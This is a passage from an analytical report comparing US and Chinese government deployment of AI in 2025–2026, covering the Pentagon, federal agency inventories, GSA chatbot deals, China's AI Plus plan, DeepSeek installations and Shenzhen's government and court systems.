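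There is no good public evidence that the PLA uses its AI systems regularly or in operations. Nobody has published a count of daily users, prompts or active accounts for any PLA system, and no documented case resembles Claude's role in the war with Iran. State media have shown armed robot dogs in military drills, but drills are not evidence of operational use, and the pictures do not show how much the robots did on their own.

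Americans learned of Claude's operational use through leaks, officials' remarks and a lawsuit, and almost no information of this kind comes out of China. The public record would look much the same if PLA planners had been using DeepSeek every day for a year, so it does not show that the PLA is two stages behind the Pentagon.

### American deployment as a reason for haste

Chinese military researchers follow American practice closely. In May 2024, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science published an analysis of how the US military was testing and using generative AI, including a 2023 project to gather and analyze open-source intelligence. Haver thinks such researchers probably want to copy what works. The analysis also covered the problems the US military had encountered, so readers could have taken it as a reason to be cautious as much as a reason to move quickly.

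Other texts come closer to an argument for haste. Xi has urged the PLA to intelligentize faster, according to McFaul and colleagues, and Chinese strategists argue that the force that adopts AI better will have an advantage. Reuters reported that party officials had presented the P60 as a sign that China was catching up with the United States in an arms race, though "arms race" may be Reuters's own phrase. These texts show a general sense of competition, but none includes a statement by a Chinese official that the PLA must buy a tool sooner because the Pentagon already has one.

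Buyers list requirements in tenders but seldom explain their motives. Requests for ways to find American ships show which enemy the PLA has in mind, but not whether it would have bought the same tools later if the Pentagon had moved more slowly.

The timing suggests that the supply of Chinese models explains the PLA's adoption better than rivalry does. The PLA requested a DeepSeek-based cyber range two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough and nine months before GenAI.mil opened. A cheap and capable Chinese model that units could run on their own networks is enough to explain those early tenders. The May 2026 request for a choice of models on an internal network is more suggestive of rivalry, since it came five months after GenAI.mil opened and resembles it. A Chinese planning document that cited GenAI.mil would be strong evidence that rivalry had hurried the PLA, but none seems to be public.

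## What US civilian agencies deployed, set against national plans

US civilian agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses, so their use of AI is much better documented than the PLA's. By the end of 2025, most large agencies had reported giving thousands of staff access to a commercial chatbot, but how often they use it is mostly unknown. The published lists grew no faster after the White House's AI Action Plan than before it.

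### What the AI Action Plan recommended

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Much of it is about private industry, data centers and exports, but one part covers the civilian government's own use of AI. The text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists six "Recommended Policy Actions" for that use, none of which has a deadline.

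| Recommended step | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make the council of chief AI officers the main place where agencies coordinate | An April 2025 memo had already ordered the council's creation |
| Let agencies lend one another AI specialists | Little public evidence |
| Build a purchasing "toolbox" from which any agency can choose among models | A shared testing platform and several discount deals |
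| Pass AI tools and uses quickly from one agency to another | Four large agencies were not yet collecting lessons to share in April 2026 |
| Give frontier models and training to all staff whose work could benefit | Wide access to chatbots, but no count of who could benefit |
| Bring together agencies that deal heavily with the public to run pilots | Little public evidence |

The fifth step is the most ambitious because the administration wanted to make it mandatory. But agencies would have to comply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the plan has no test for deciding which employees' work could benefit, so an agency could give a chatbot to half its staff and claim full compliance.

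An executive order that accompanied the plan sets the firm deadlines. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to issue guidance on buying only language models that are accurate, objective and ideologically neutral. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. The order adds a check to each purchase, so it is more likely to slow adoption than to speed it up.

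Despite the plan's title, the administration justified the civilian steps by promising the public better service, without mentioning China. It used the language of competition in the next part, calling for aggressive adoption of AI in the armed forces to keep America's "global military preeminence". The Pentagon's steps have no dates either. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile security establishments have adopted AI. No such comparison seems to be public.

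The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 commits them to internal safety teams and outside auditors, and sets no adoption target.

### The budget office's memos of April 2025

Agencies had received more binding instructions on 3 April 2025, when OMB issued one memo on using AI and another on buying it. These replaced two Biden-era memos from March and September 2024. The new memo on use carried out a January 2025 order whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office gave a more practical reason, saying that agencies had fallen behind largely because of needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

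Gourley's *White House orders federal agencies to accelerate AI adoption* reports that the memo on use sets deadlines of 60 to 365 days, including 270 days for agencies to write policies on generative AI. OMB's director had 90 days to create the council of chief AI officers, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. That deadline passed three weeks before the Action Plan recommended making the same council official, so at least one of the plan's six steps was not new.

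Much of the Biden system remained in place, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also argues. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, publish yearly inventories and take extra care with risky uses. The Federation of American Scientists found that the new memo was similar to the old one but was more flexible and left more decisions to each agency.

The 2024 and 2025 rules differ most clearly in which uses need extra safeguards. The 2024 rules required them where AI could "control or significantly influence" an outcome that affected people's rights or safety. The 2025 rules require them for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision. Suppose software marks a benefit claim as suspicious, and a clerk sees the mark before deciding. The mark clearly influences the decision, so the 2024 rules would probably cover the software.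 Under the 2025 rules, the agency could argue that the clerk's own reading of the file was the principal basis.

Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security have applied the new test differently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement declared uses not high-impact if the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled similar uses high-impact. Across the government, agencies flagged 12.3% of uses as risky in 2025, down from 16.5% in 2024. But they kept the flag on 85% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match across the two years, so the narrower definition has exempted few existing systems from the safeguards.

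The safeguards may not have slowed deployment much anyway. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply them to high-impact uses or stop those uses. In the 2025 inventories, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about risk controls. Agencies had evidently deployed these systems without completing the documentation, or at least without publishing it.

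OMB's memo on purchasing has had less visible effect. OMB wanted agencies to use an online repository, run by the General Services Administration (GSA), to share what they learned from buying AI. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, GSA, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. None of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons, because their policies did not require it. One agency might therefore spend months negotiating who owns the data that staff type into a chatbot when another had already settled the question. All four agreed to change their policies.

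### Chatbots for a dollar or less

GSA made three cheap chatbot deals within about two weeks in August 2025 under OneGov, its program for negotiating software prices for the whole government. The dates below come from Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026), a web explainer, and the final column also draws on later news reports.

| Product | Announced | Price | Low-price offer ended | What followed |
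|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage charges until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | 12 August 2025 | $1 | 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage charges |
| Gemini | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | 15 November 2026 | A further extension |

Token Runner treats the price of Claude as a dollar per agency, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it as a dollar per user. An agency with 50,000 users would pay $1 under the first reading and $50,000 under the second, though either price is tiny for a large department.

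Google seems to have set its price at 47 cents to undercut the other two. The deals came soon after the Action Plan and helped with its goal of wide access, but companies competing for government customers had reason to make such offers even without the plan.

According to Token Runner, GSA says the deals reach about 3.5 million federal employees, which can only mean that these employees have access. The number also seems to include the armed forces, because the civilian workforce outside the Postal Service is little more than two million. Robles (2026) reported GSA's estimate of the savings in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*. GSA calculates savings against list prices, and nobody has audited the result. An agency that gets a $1 million license for $1 has saved nearly $1 million only if it would otherwise have paid the full price.

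Pricing changed in the fall of 2026. Under the new ChatGPT deal, agencies pay for the text the model reads and writes, with no access fee or minimum order, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a similar deal for Claude. GSA announced the Claude deal eight months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so civilian purchasing had by then diverged somewhat from the Pentagon's. Google again extended its existing Gemini deal instead, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

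The new prices will be a better test of demand because agencies now pay only for what they use. When a chatbot cost an agency a dollar, managers had no reason to care whether anyone used it. If use holds up, agencies must think the chatbots are worth paying for. If managers start rationing them, some of the access gained in 2025 was due to the low price.

### USAi, the shared testing platform

In August 2025, GSA also opened USAi, a website where agencies can try chatbots, code generation and document summaries before deciding what to buy. GSA said in its launch announcement that USAi was free to agencies and directly supported the Action Plan. The site opened only weeks after the plan was released, so GSA had almost certainly begun building it earlier.

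By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using USAi, and GSA hoped to add 60 more by the end of the year, MeriTalk reported. There seems to be no later count. The number of agencies is a poor guide to the number of users, since an agency might have enrolled ten software testers or its whole staff. GSA began charging for the platform in September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). Small agencies may find the fee harder to cover, and they have the fewest specialists to test models on their own.

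GSA's work under the plan also included security approval. FedRAMP, the shared security review for cloud services, began giving priority to chatbots meant for routine use by federal staff. GSA expected to finish the first three of these approvals in January 2026 (*AI in action*, 2025), all at the "Low" level, which is for systems where a breach would do only limited harm. An agency that wanted to put medical or tax records into a chatbot would need one approved at a higher level.

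### How many civilian staff have a chatbot, and how many use it

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

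That is hard to take literally. At least six of the 24, including the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have fewer than 10,000 employees, so at most 18, or exactly three quarters, could have met Ueland's description. He may have counted contractors or left out some of the smaller agencies. Even so, access had clearly expanded a lot since 2023, when several agencies were blocking ChatGPT.

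Health and Human Services gave all its staff access to ChatGPT in September 2025. The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, and in an earlier funding round it received $18.2 million from a federal technology fund to use generative AI in diplomacy. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other evidence from inspections of health facilities (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). This is closer to operational use than drafting emails, because the audits can lead to changes in how hospitals treat patients.

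Civilian agencies seem to have published no figure for daily or weekly AI use across their whole workforce, not even one as vague as the Pentagon's figure of about half a million near-daily users. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with estimated license counts, which again measure access rather than use.

GSA may soon be able to fill this gap. Under the new ChatGPT deal, OpenAI must give GSA data on use and cost savings, and the two will review progress after a year, Bot Mutiny reports. Outsiders could tell regular use from mere access if GSA published the number of people active each week in each department, but it has not said it will.

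### What the federal inventories count

OMB has collected agencies' lists of current and planned AI uses every year since before ChatGPT's release. Brookings counted 710 uses for 2023 and more than 3,600 for 2025. The 2024 total below is calculated from Brookings' growth rate, and the generative AI figures come from GAO's study of 11 agencies. No totals for 2026 seem to be public yet.

| Inventory year | Total uses | In operation | Generative share at GAO's 11 agencies |
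|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | No comparable figure | 32 of 571 (6%) |
| 2024 | About 2,130 | No comparable figure | 282 of 1,110 (25%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 29% to 38% | No figure |

FedScoop reported that the number of AI uses listed by agencies grew nearly 70% in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 105% growth because it compared the new total with 1,757 uses for 2024. That 2024 figure seems to be an early count from before every agency had submitted its list, which would make 70% the fairer growth rate.

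Between 29% and 38% of the listed uses are in operation, excluding pilots, depending on how many of the 338 uses without a recorded stage are deployed. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that rebuilds the list from OMB's data file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 of the 3,611 total without a stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,818 as "deployed or piloted". This equals the total minus the pre-deployment and retired uses, so it must include the 338.

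OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use as operational if it is "actively authorized or utilized". An agency could therefore list a tool as deployed if it had approved the tool but nobody had used it.

Thirteen large agencies reported 76% of the uses on the list, up from 69% a year earlier. Health and Human Services reported the most, followed by NASA. The 11 small agencies that took part listed only 60 uses between them. Small agencies may have fewer tasks that suit AI, but they also have less money and fewer people to experiment with it.

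### Why the yearly totals are hard to compare

NASA's list grew from 18 AI uses to 425 in a year. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed greatly and that the rise came from reporting, mainly the inclusion of research and development projects that NASA had previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total would have grown by about 50% instead of 70%. The Energy Department's list more than quadrupled in the same year, and it has also swung widely in the past when the treatment of research changed. According to GAO, both agencies' totals fell in 2024 because the rule on research was clarified.

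OMB's 2025 inventory rules let agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively. These include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code and transcribing meetings, which are the main ways office staff use chatbots. A department that gives ChatGPT to 60,000 people may report each of these uses once, no matter how many offices have adopted it, while a prototype being tested by five engineers gets its own entry. The inventory is therefore least useful for measuring the biggest change of 2025, the spread of chatbots. The rules would also make it hard to compare generative AI's share of reported uses that year with GAO's figures for 2023 and 2024.

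The totals leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and therefore GenAI.mil and Maven. Civilian agencies may also withhold sensitive uses from the public version. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that the IRS had 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it. According to Brookings, the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office.

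Only some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, and some listed the same tool once for every office that had it. Collins (2026), in *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, reports that GAO found Small Business Administration officials had not reported uses consistently.

Given those limits, the inventories contain no evidence that the 2025 memos or the Action Plan sped up civilian adoption. The total tripled between 2023 and 2024, under Biden's stricter rules, as agencies added about 1,400 uses. They added about 1,500 the next year, or fewer than 1,100 excluding NASA. The ninefold rise in generative AI uses that GAO found also came before the new memos. The spread of chatbots to whole departments, which is barely visible in the inventories, would be better evidence for crediting the Trump administration with faster adoption.

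### What still slows civilian agencies

Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies, who described obstacles that a national plan cannot quickly remove. Agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will cost and do long before they can buy it. An authority to operate is based on a security assessment made at one point in time, and a major change to the software usually triggers another. AI developers may release several new models while that assessment is under way.

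Skilled staff are also scarce. The government advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its study in April 2026, it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The administration cut the federal workforce over the same period, and recent hires, including many AI specialists, were the easiest to dismiss. Staff who link AI with those cuts may be reluctant to help it succeed. But short-staffed offices may have turned to chatbots, as some did at the Pentagon, so the cuts may have sped up the use of simple tools while slowing more difficult projects.

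Technologists interviewed by Brookings who had turned a pilot into a working system stressed that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. In many cases, White House directives under both Biden and Trump had also helped them justify the work. This is some evidence that pressure from the White House influences the offices that deploy AI, although a directive to cut paperwork could provide the same justification as one about beating China.

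## What Chinese civilian government deployed, set against national plans

China publishes no equivalent of the US inventories of federal AI uses, so outsiders have to rely on city announcements, state media and a few independent studies to learn what its civilian offices use. Dozens of provinces and cities installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025, months before the central government published its national plan for AI adoption. Figures for actual use are rare, and the best ones come from a court AI system that was running before DeepSeek became famous.

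### The AI Plus plan and its targets

On 26 August 2025 the State Council (2025) published a ten-year plan, usually called "AI Plus", for spreading AI through China's economy and society. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, robots and home appliances.

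The State Council set neither percentage, nor any other number, as a target for government offices. It wrote only that AI's role in public governance should be "significantly enhanced" by 2027 and that officials should introduce AI in a safe and orderly way.

The State Council also did not explain how to measure penetration, as an explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Australia notes. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, writes that he asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the percentages applied to the six fields or to the whole economy, and got a variety of answers. The newsletter Geopolitechs took the first target to mean more than 70% of people in China.

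If 80 of a town's 100 civil servants carry a phone with an AI assistant and five use an agent to process permits, the town could report 80% or 5%, depending on the definition.

In May 2026 China's market regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, issued guidelines on measuring AI, according to Huanqiu's *两部门发文围绕六大部分系统布局,聚焦人工智能测量问题* (2026). The article also cites a Chinese think tank's complaint that manufacturers overuse the label "AI device" because there is no agreed definition. There still seems to be no official method for calculating the 70%.

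The available progress figures cover the general population and manufacturers, and do not show how many civil servants use AI. By December 2025 China had 602 million users of generative AI, or 42.8% of the population, up 25.2 percentage points in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). That is about 54% of internet users. A progress report summarized by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) put AI adoption among larger manufacturers at more than 30%.

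### Growth, public services or competition

The State Council justified AI Plus mainly by citing economic growth and better services, and did not mention the United States. In an explainer quoted in Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, the NDRC presented the plan as a way to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Trivium, a research firm, thinks Beijing wants a new source of growth as the workforce shrinks, though it also lists "rising geopolitical headwinds" among the reasons.

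Competition is more visible in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan, as quoted in Alibaba Cloud's slide deck *数字政府2.0* (2026), calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It is more cautious about government, where it calls for deploying large models in a safe, steady and orderly way, much as AI Plus does. MERICS, a German research institute, had expected AI Plus to set the tone for the plan.

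Alibaba Cloud, which sells services to governments, also listed the White House's April 2025 memo on federal AI use in its slides, alongside British and French plans, as part of a worldwide trend. The government of Longhua, a district of Shenzhen, took a similar view in its five-year plan, *深圳市龙华区数字政府建设第十五个五年规划*, which describes digital government as something major countries choose to become more competitive. Chinese officials evidently compare themselves with other countries, but these documents give little sign that they were trying to beat American agencies in particular.

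Local governments also deploy AI to support local industry. In December 2024 Shenzhen offered up to 50 million yuan a year, about $7 million, to open public services and other settings to companies developing AI products. A city that does this gets a tool for its staff and gives a local firm its first customer.

### The DeepSeek installations of early 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in February Shenzhen began offering DeepSeek's models to all its districts and departments. China Services Info reported that at least eight cities had announced by mid-February that they were using the models. China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* cites a Chinese think tank, Zhiding, which counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March.

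"Fully deployed" probably overstates what most of these local governments had done. In Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, the first deployment covered a chatbot for questions about city administration, the city's non-emergency hotline and an emergency dispatch system that could suggest first aid. Beijing's city government started with an AI adviser for people registering a business. Lack of computing power held back other places.

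Even so, the fastest cities were using a new model in some form about a month after its public release. Hegseth set the Pentagon a similar target a year later. The Chinese cities had an easier task because DeepSeek's model was open-weight and they mostly used it for unclassified work.

DeepSeek's arrival also explains why so many governments adopted it at around the same time. Before then, the best language models were either foreign-controlled or closed, which made them risky or expensive for state bodies, according to Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025). These adoptions came six months before AI Plus, so that policy cannot have caused them, although the slogan had been in use since 2024.

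A few months later, enthusiasm had faded, at least among hardware vendors. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarizes an investigation by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone into "all-in-one machines", servers that come with DeepSeek already installed. Leiphone asked many industry insiders about repeat orders and found only one leading vendor that had received any, from a research institute that bought two more machines. After April, inquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Vendors often announced that an installation was complete before adapting the software to the customer's work.

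Ding concluded that the early buyers, mostly local governments and state-owned companies, wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek. That fits his long-held view that China is weak at spreading new technology. But slow sales of one kind of machine don't prove that use was low, since a department in Shenzhen that could use the city's shared model had no reason to buy its own machine.

### Futian's "digital employees"

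Futian, a central district of Shenzhen, attracted wide attention in February 2025 when it introduced 70 "AI digital employees". They are 70 accounts on one system, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a briefing for legislators about to visit the city. The district listed 240 uses for them, including correcting the format of official documents, assigning tasks to departments and finding companies that might invest in Futian.

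One of the enforcement tools drafts legal documents. After an officer interviews someone suspected of breaking a rule, the model turns the interview record into a first draft. Each digital employee has a human "guardian". Under the district's rules, the system may not make decisions on its own, and its output has no effect until the guardian confirms it.

Futian released a government model built on Huawei's Pangu in July 2023 and issued its rules on guardians in September 2024. When DeepSeek released R1, the district could therefore connect a better model to a system it already had. The deployment came a few weeks after R1's release, but about 19 months after Futian's own project began.

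In March 2026 Futian introduced a second version, with agents that can carry out several steps by themselves. *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) describes how an agent handles a business's application to change a hygiene permit. The agent downloads seven documents, including identity papers and existing permits, checks them and writes a report with a recommended conclusion. A member of staff then reviews the application. The first check used to take up to a working day and now takes minutes. Applications probably spent much of that day in a queue, so the change may save applicants more time than it saves staff.

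The district also uses the agents to analyze complaints. Staff used to spend up to a month sorting thousands of them by hand, looking for causes and writing a report. With the new version, a researcher gives one command and gets a draft report with suggested improvements. The draft is harder to check than a hygiene permit, because an official who hasn't read the complaints may not notice if it gives the wrong cause.

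Some of the boldest claims come from the supplier, whose chief scientist says in *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (Chen, 2026) that the agents achieve "exponential growth in capability" by teaching themselves. He offers no measurements. Li Xiaoming, a district official, gave a more modest purpose, to relieve front-line staff of long, tedious tasks.

Futian was still trying out the agents at community service points in March and said it would expand their use once it had checked their reliability. The published accounts do not include the number of permits processed, how often staff corrected the reports or how many people used the system each day. Some staff clearly rely on it for official work, but there is no way to tell how many.

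### Police and public security

In AI Plus, the State Council called for more AI in public-security warning systems and in identifying information online. The best evidence of how police have used language models shows much more ordinary uses. Cheung and Lau report that police were trying out DeepSeek in 2025 to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the spot. They say that most of this was at the pilot stage and that the main use was drafting documents, but their source for the main use is a 2024 book, published before the wave of DeepSeek installations. Futian's enforcement tool is a better-documented example of the same kind of work.

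Cheung and Lau also describe more alarming uses, in which DeepSeek helps cameras analyze faces, vehicles and crowds in real time and predicts where trouble will start. Their sources for these claims are articles in policing journals and a security-industry magazine. One article covers the opportunities DeepSeek offers the security industry, so it is closer to a sales forecast than a record of use. R1 handles only text, so other software would have to analyze the video. In March 2025, China Brief found no evidence that DeepSeek was being used for surveillance, but described such use as highly likely to follow.

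Chinese police were buying other kinds of surveillance AI years before the DeepSeek wave, so counting all police AI as part of that wave would date much of it too late. Sheehan gives the example of a Beijing police branch that, after the 2017 national AI plan, spent 2.75 million yuan (then about $437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras.

Some projects may be mainly for show. Global Times' *Humanoid robots and DeepSeek AI employees deployed in Shenzhen* (2025) reports that Shenzhen's Nanshan district had a humanoid robot serving as a community worker and police officer in February 2025. Such a robot attracts good publicity even if it does no useful police work.

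### The central guidance of October 2025

To impose some order, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the NDRC jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) on 10 October 2025. The guidelines suggested 13 uses, including public enquiries, document drafting, disaster warnings and help for enforcement officers. Models were to play only a "supportive" role. Offices had to warn users about the models' limits, label their output and keep state secrets out of unclassified systems.

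The regulators warned against "digital formalism". In Communist Party language, formalism is work that officials do for appearances. The regulators told departments not to chase technological leadership blindly, build duplicate or ineffective systems, or force staff to use them. The last warning contrasts with Hegseth's decision at the Pentagon to make heavy use a basis for future funding.

Such warnings predate the DeepSeek wave. CAICT's *数字政府建设发展研究报告* (2025), from a state research institute, lists several earlier rules against waste in digital government, including one against "face projects", which exist mainly to make officials look good. The repetition suggests the problem is persistent, but the regulators did not publish a count of wasteful AI projects.

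To prevent duplication, the guidance concentrates models at higher levels of government. Provinces may run models and offer them to the cities below. Counties should "in principle" use the same models as the government above them and not build their own. Futian and Longgang, another Shenzhen district, are at the county level, and both had already built their own systems. Futian introduced its agents five months after the guidance, so "in principle" evidently allowed some exceptions. The regulators had also encouraged experiments with agents.

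The regulators also suggested that companies build and run the systems while governments pay according to use. If that becomes normal, invoices will show which offices need their models, as the new prices for ChatGPT and Claude may in Washington. But they described the guidance as a basic reference, and it has no deadlines or penalties.

### Why offices install systems that few people use

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls plans such as AI Plus "call-and-response" policies. Leaders in Beijing signal that a technology is a priority, and that signal matters more than the exact targets. Local officials who act on it can expect better performance marks and faster promotion.

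Suppose a district leader can either install DeepSeek or spend two years correcting old permit records so that a model can use them. The local newspaper would report the installation within a week. The corrected records would probably save more time, but the leader may have moved to another post before anyone notices. The leader's superiors can easily check whether a model is running, but would find it much harder to tell whether clerks use it.

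Targets can add to the pressure. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (December 2025) commits the city to passing 70% penetration in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% by 2027. The city had an incentive to promise more than Beijing asked for, and doing so is less risky because there is no agreed measure of penetration.

Tight budgets probably make shallow adoption more likely. Sheehan cites a fall in government revenue from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and says many local governments are struggling to pay their bills. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so even a poor city can respond to Beijing's signal, but connecting a model to old databases and training staff to use it costs far more.

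Sheehan thinks earlier campaigns with the same incentives, for internet services in 2015 and AI in 2017, wasted money on many individual projects but sped up both industries. He adds that a national plan gives officials political cover to experiment. He is more doubtful about AI Plus, because governments and investors have less money and AI is harder to build into an organization than mobile payments were. If AI does spread quickly in China, he expects the reason to be something other than the plan, such as an economic recovery or cheaper integration.

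Nobody seems to have audited how many of the 2025 installations are in regular use. The case that many are idle rests on salespeople's accounts, the regulators' warnings and what is known about officials' incentives. Longhua's government gave milder evidence of the same problem when it conceded in its five-year plan that it still needed to integrate digital technology more closely with its work.

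### Systems that appear to save time

City governments have published many figures for time saved, but their quality varies widely. One of the largest, in Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China*, is a forecast. The table compares it with four reported results.

| System | Reported gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou hotline (China Services Info) | Average wait down 43%; 97% of calls sent to the right office | DeepSeek was one of several upgrades |
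| Liaoning hotline (Global Times) | Organizing data 20 times faster than by hand | Expected, not measured |
| Futian document checker (Hong Kong Legislative Council) | Review time down 90% | Covers one step in handling a document |
| Futian permit agent (Wei) | First check cut from up to a day to minutes | Still on trial |
| Shenzhen court system (Hong Kong Legislative Council) | Average case closes 38 days sooner | No comparison with other courts |

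The Guangzhou figures are fairly believable because a call center can record waiting times automatically. But they come from the city itself, and measuring DeepSeek's effect would require separating it from that of the other new technology.

Accuracy limits how much time a system saves. Shenzhen's public chatbot, which draws on more than 90,000 policy documents, answered nearly 90% of questions correctly in tests. That may be accurate enough for finding the right form, but if 1,000 residents ask about benefits, about 100 will get a wrong answer, and some of them will still call the office.

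The strongest evidence of use comes from the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which launched its AI system in June 2024, seven months before R1's release. The software checks whether a new case meets the filing requirements, organizes the case file and prepares an outline for the hearing. After the judge has decided, it drafts the judgment. Judges must review its work at every stage.

By March 2025 the system had carried out 4.74 million instructions, helped judges read 170,000 case files and helped draft 160,000 documents. These figures show large-scale operational use, but not how heavily judges edited the drafts.

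The court also reported a 24% fall in the appeal rate, which is harder to attribute to AI. Its system also helps mediators settle disputes out of court, so the cases that reach a judge may differ from those of earlier years. Comparing the court with similar courts that did not yet have the system would give a better estimate of both the time saved and the effect on appeals.

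## Whether rivalry shortened the timelines

Government staff took up AI quickly in 2025 and 2026, but so did civil servants in Singapore and American workers whose employers have no military rival. The best evidence that rivalry with China made a difference is the money the Pentagon requested for drones and computing power. There is only weak evidence that the rivalry brought chatbots to office staff sooner.

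A shorter timeline is evidence that rivalry sped up deployment only if the time between the same two steps fell after the rivalry intensified, and fell by more than it would have anyway. Nobody can observe how quickly the Pentagon would have deployed AI without a Chinese competitor, so researchers have to estimate it from earlier technologies, other employers and other governments. These cases all differ from the Pentagon's deployment of AI in several ways besides rivalry.

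### Lags before and after 2025

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil three years after ChatGPT's public release, and some later steps took only months. Most of these intervals start from different events, so the shorter ones don't necessarily show a sharp acceleration.

| Step | Starting event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force opens NIPRGPT, June 2024 | ChatGPT's public release | About 18 months |
| Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, December 2025 | ChatGPT's public release | About 36 months |
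| Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, December 2025 | The order to launch it | 54 days |
| ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil, August 2026 | ChatGPT's public release | 45 months |
| ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil, August 2026 | The announcement that it would | 203 days |
| Military brings a new supplier onto classified networks, before the Anthropic dispute | Start of the process | 18 months or longer |
| The same, after the dispute | Start of the process | Under three months |

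Comparing 36 months with 54 days means comparing the wait for a decision with the time it took to carry it out. Deployment looks slower when each product is measured from its release date. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, and Gemini reached GenAI.mil two years later. ChatGPT arrived after Gemini and took almost twice as long from its own release.

The 36-month figure also makes the Pentagon look slower before 2025 than it was. The Air Force had released NIPRGPT under President Biden, and more than 700,000 people had used it by the time GenAI.mil opened.

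Only the two rows about classified networks measure the same process twice. They are based on what a few suppliers told Reuters, in the story that KSL published. So some approvals probably got faster in 2026, but there is no good series of lags to show a general acceleration.

Cloud computing, or computing power rented over the internet, is a useful comparison because, as with AI, the government had to buy it from commercial companies and approve it for sensitive data. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006. The White House told agencies to prefer the cloud in December 2010, and the CIA began using a private cloud built by Amazon in 2014. The Pentagon chose Microsoft for a department-wide contract in October 2019, canceled it in July 2021 after Amazon sued, and awarded contracts to four companies in December 2022. Lasting department-wide contracts therefore came 16 years after the commercial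 product, while GenAI.mil came three years after ChatGPT.

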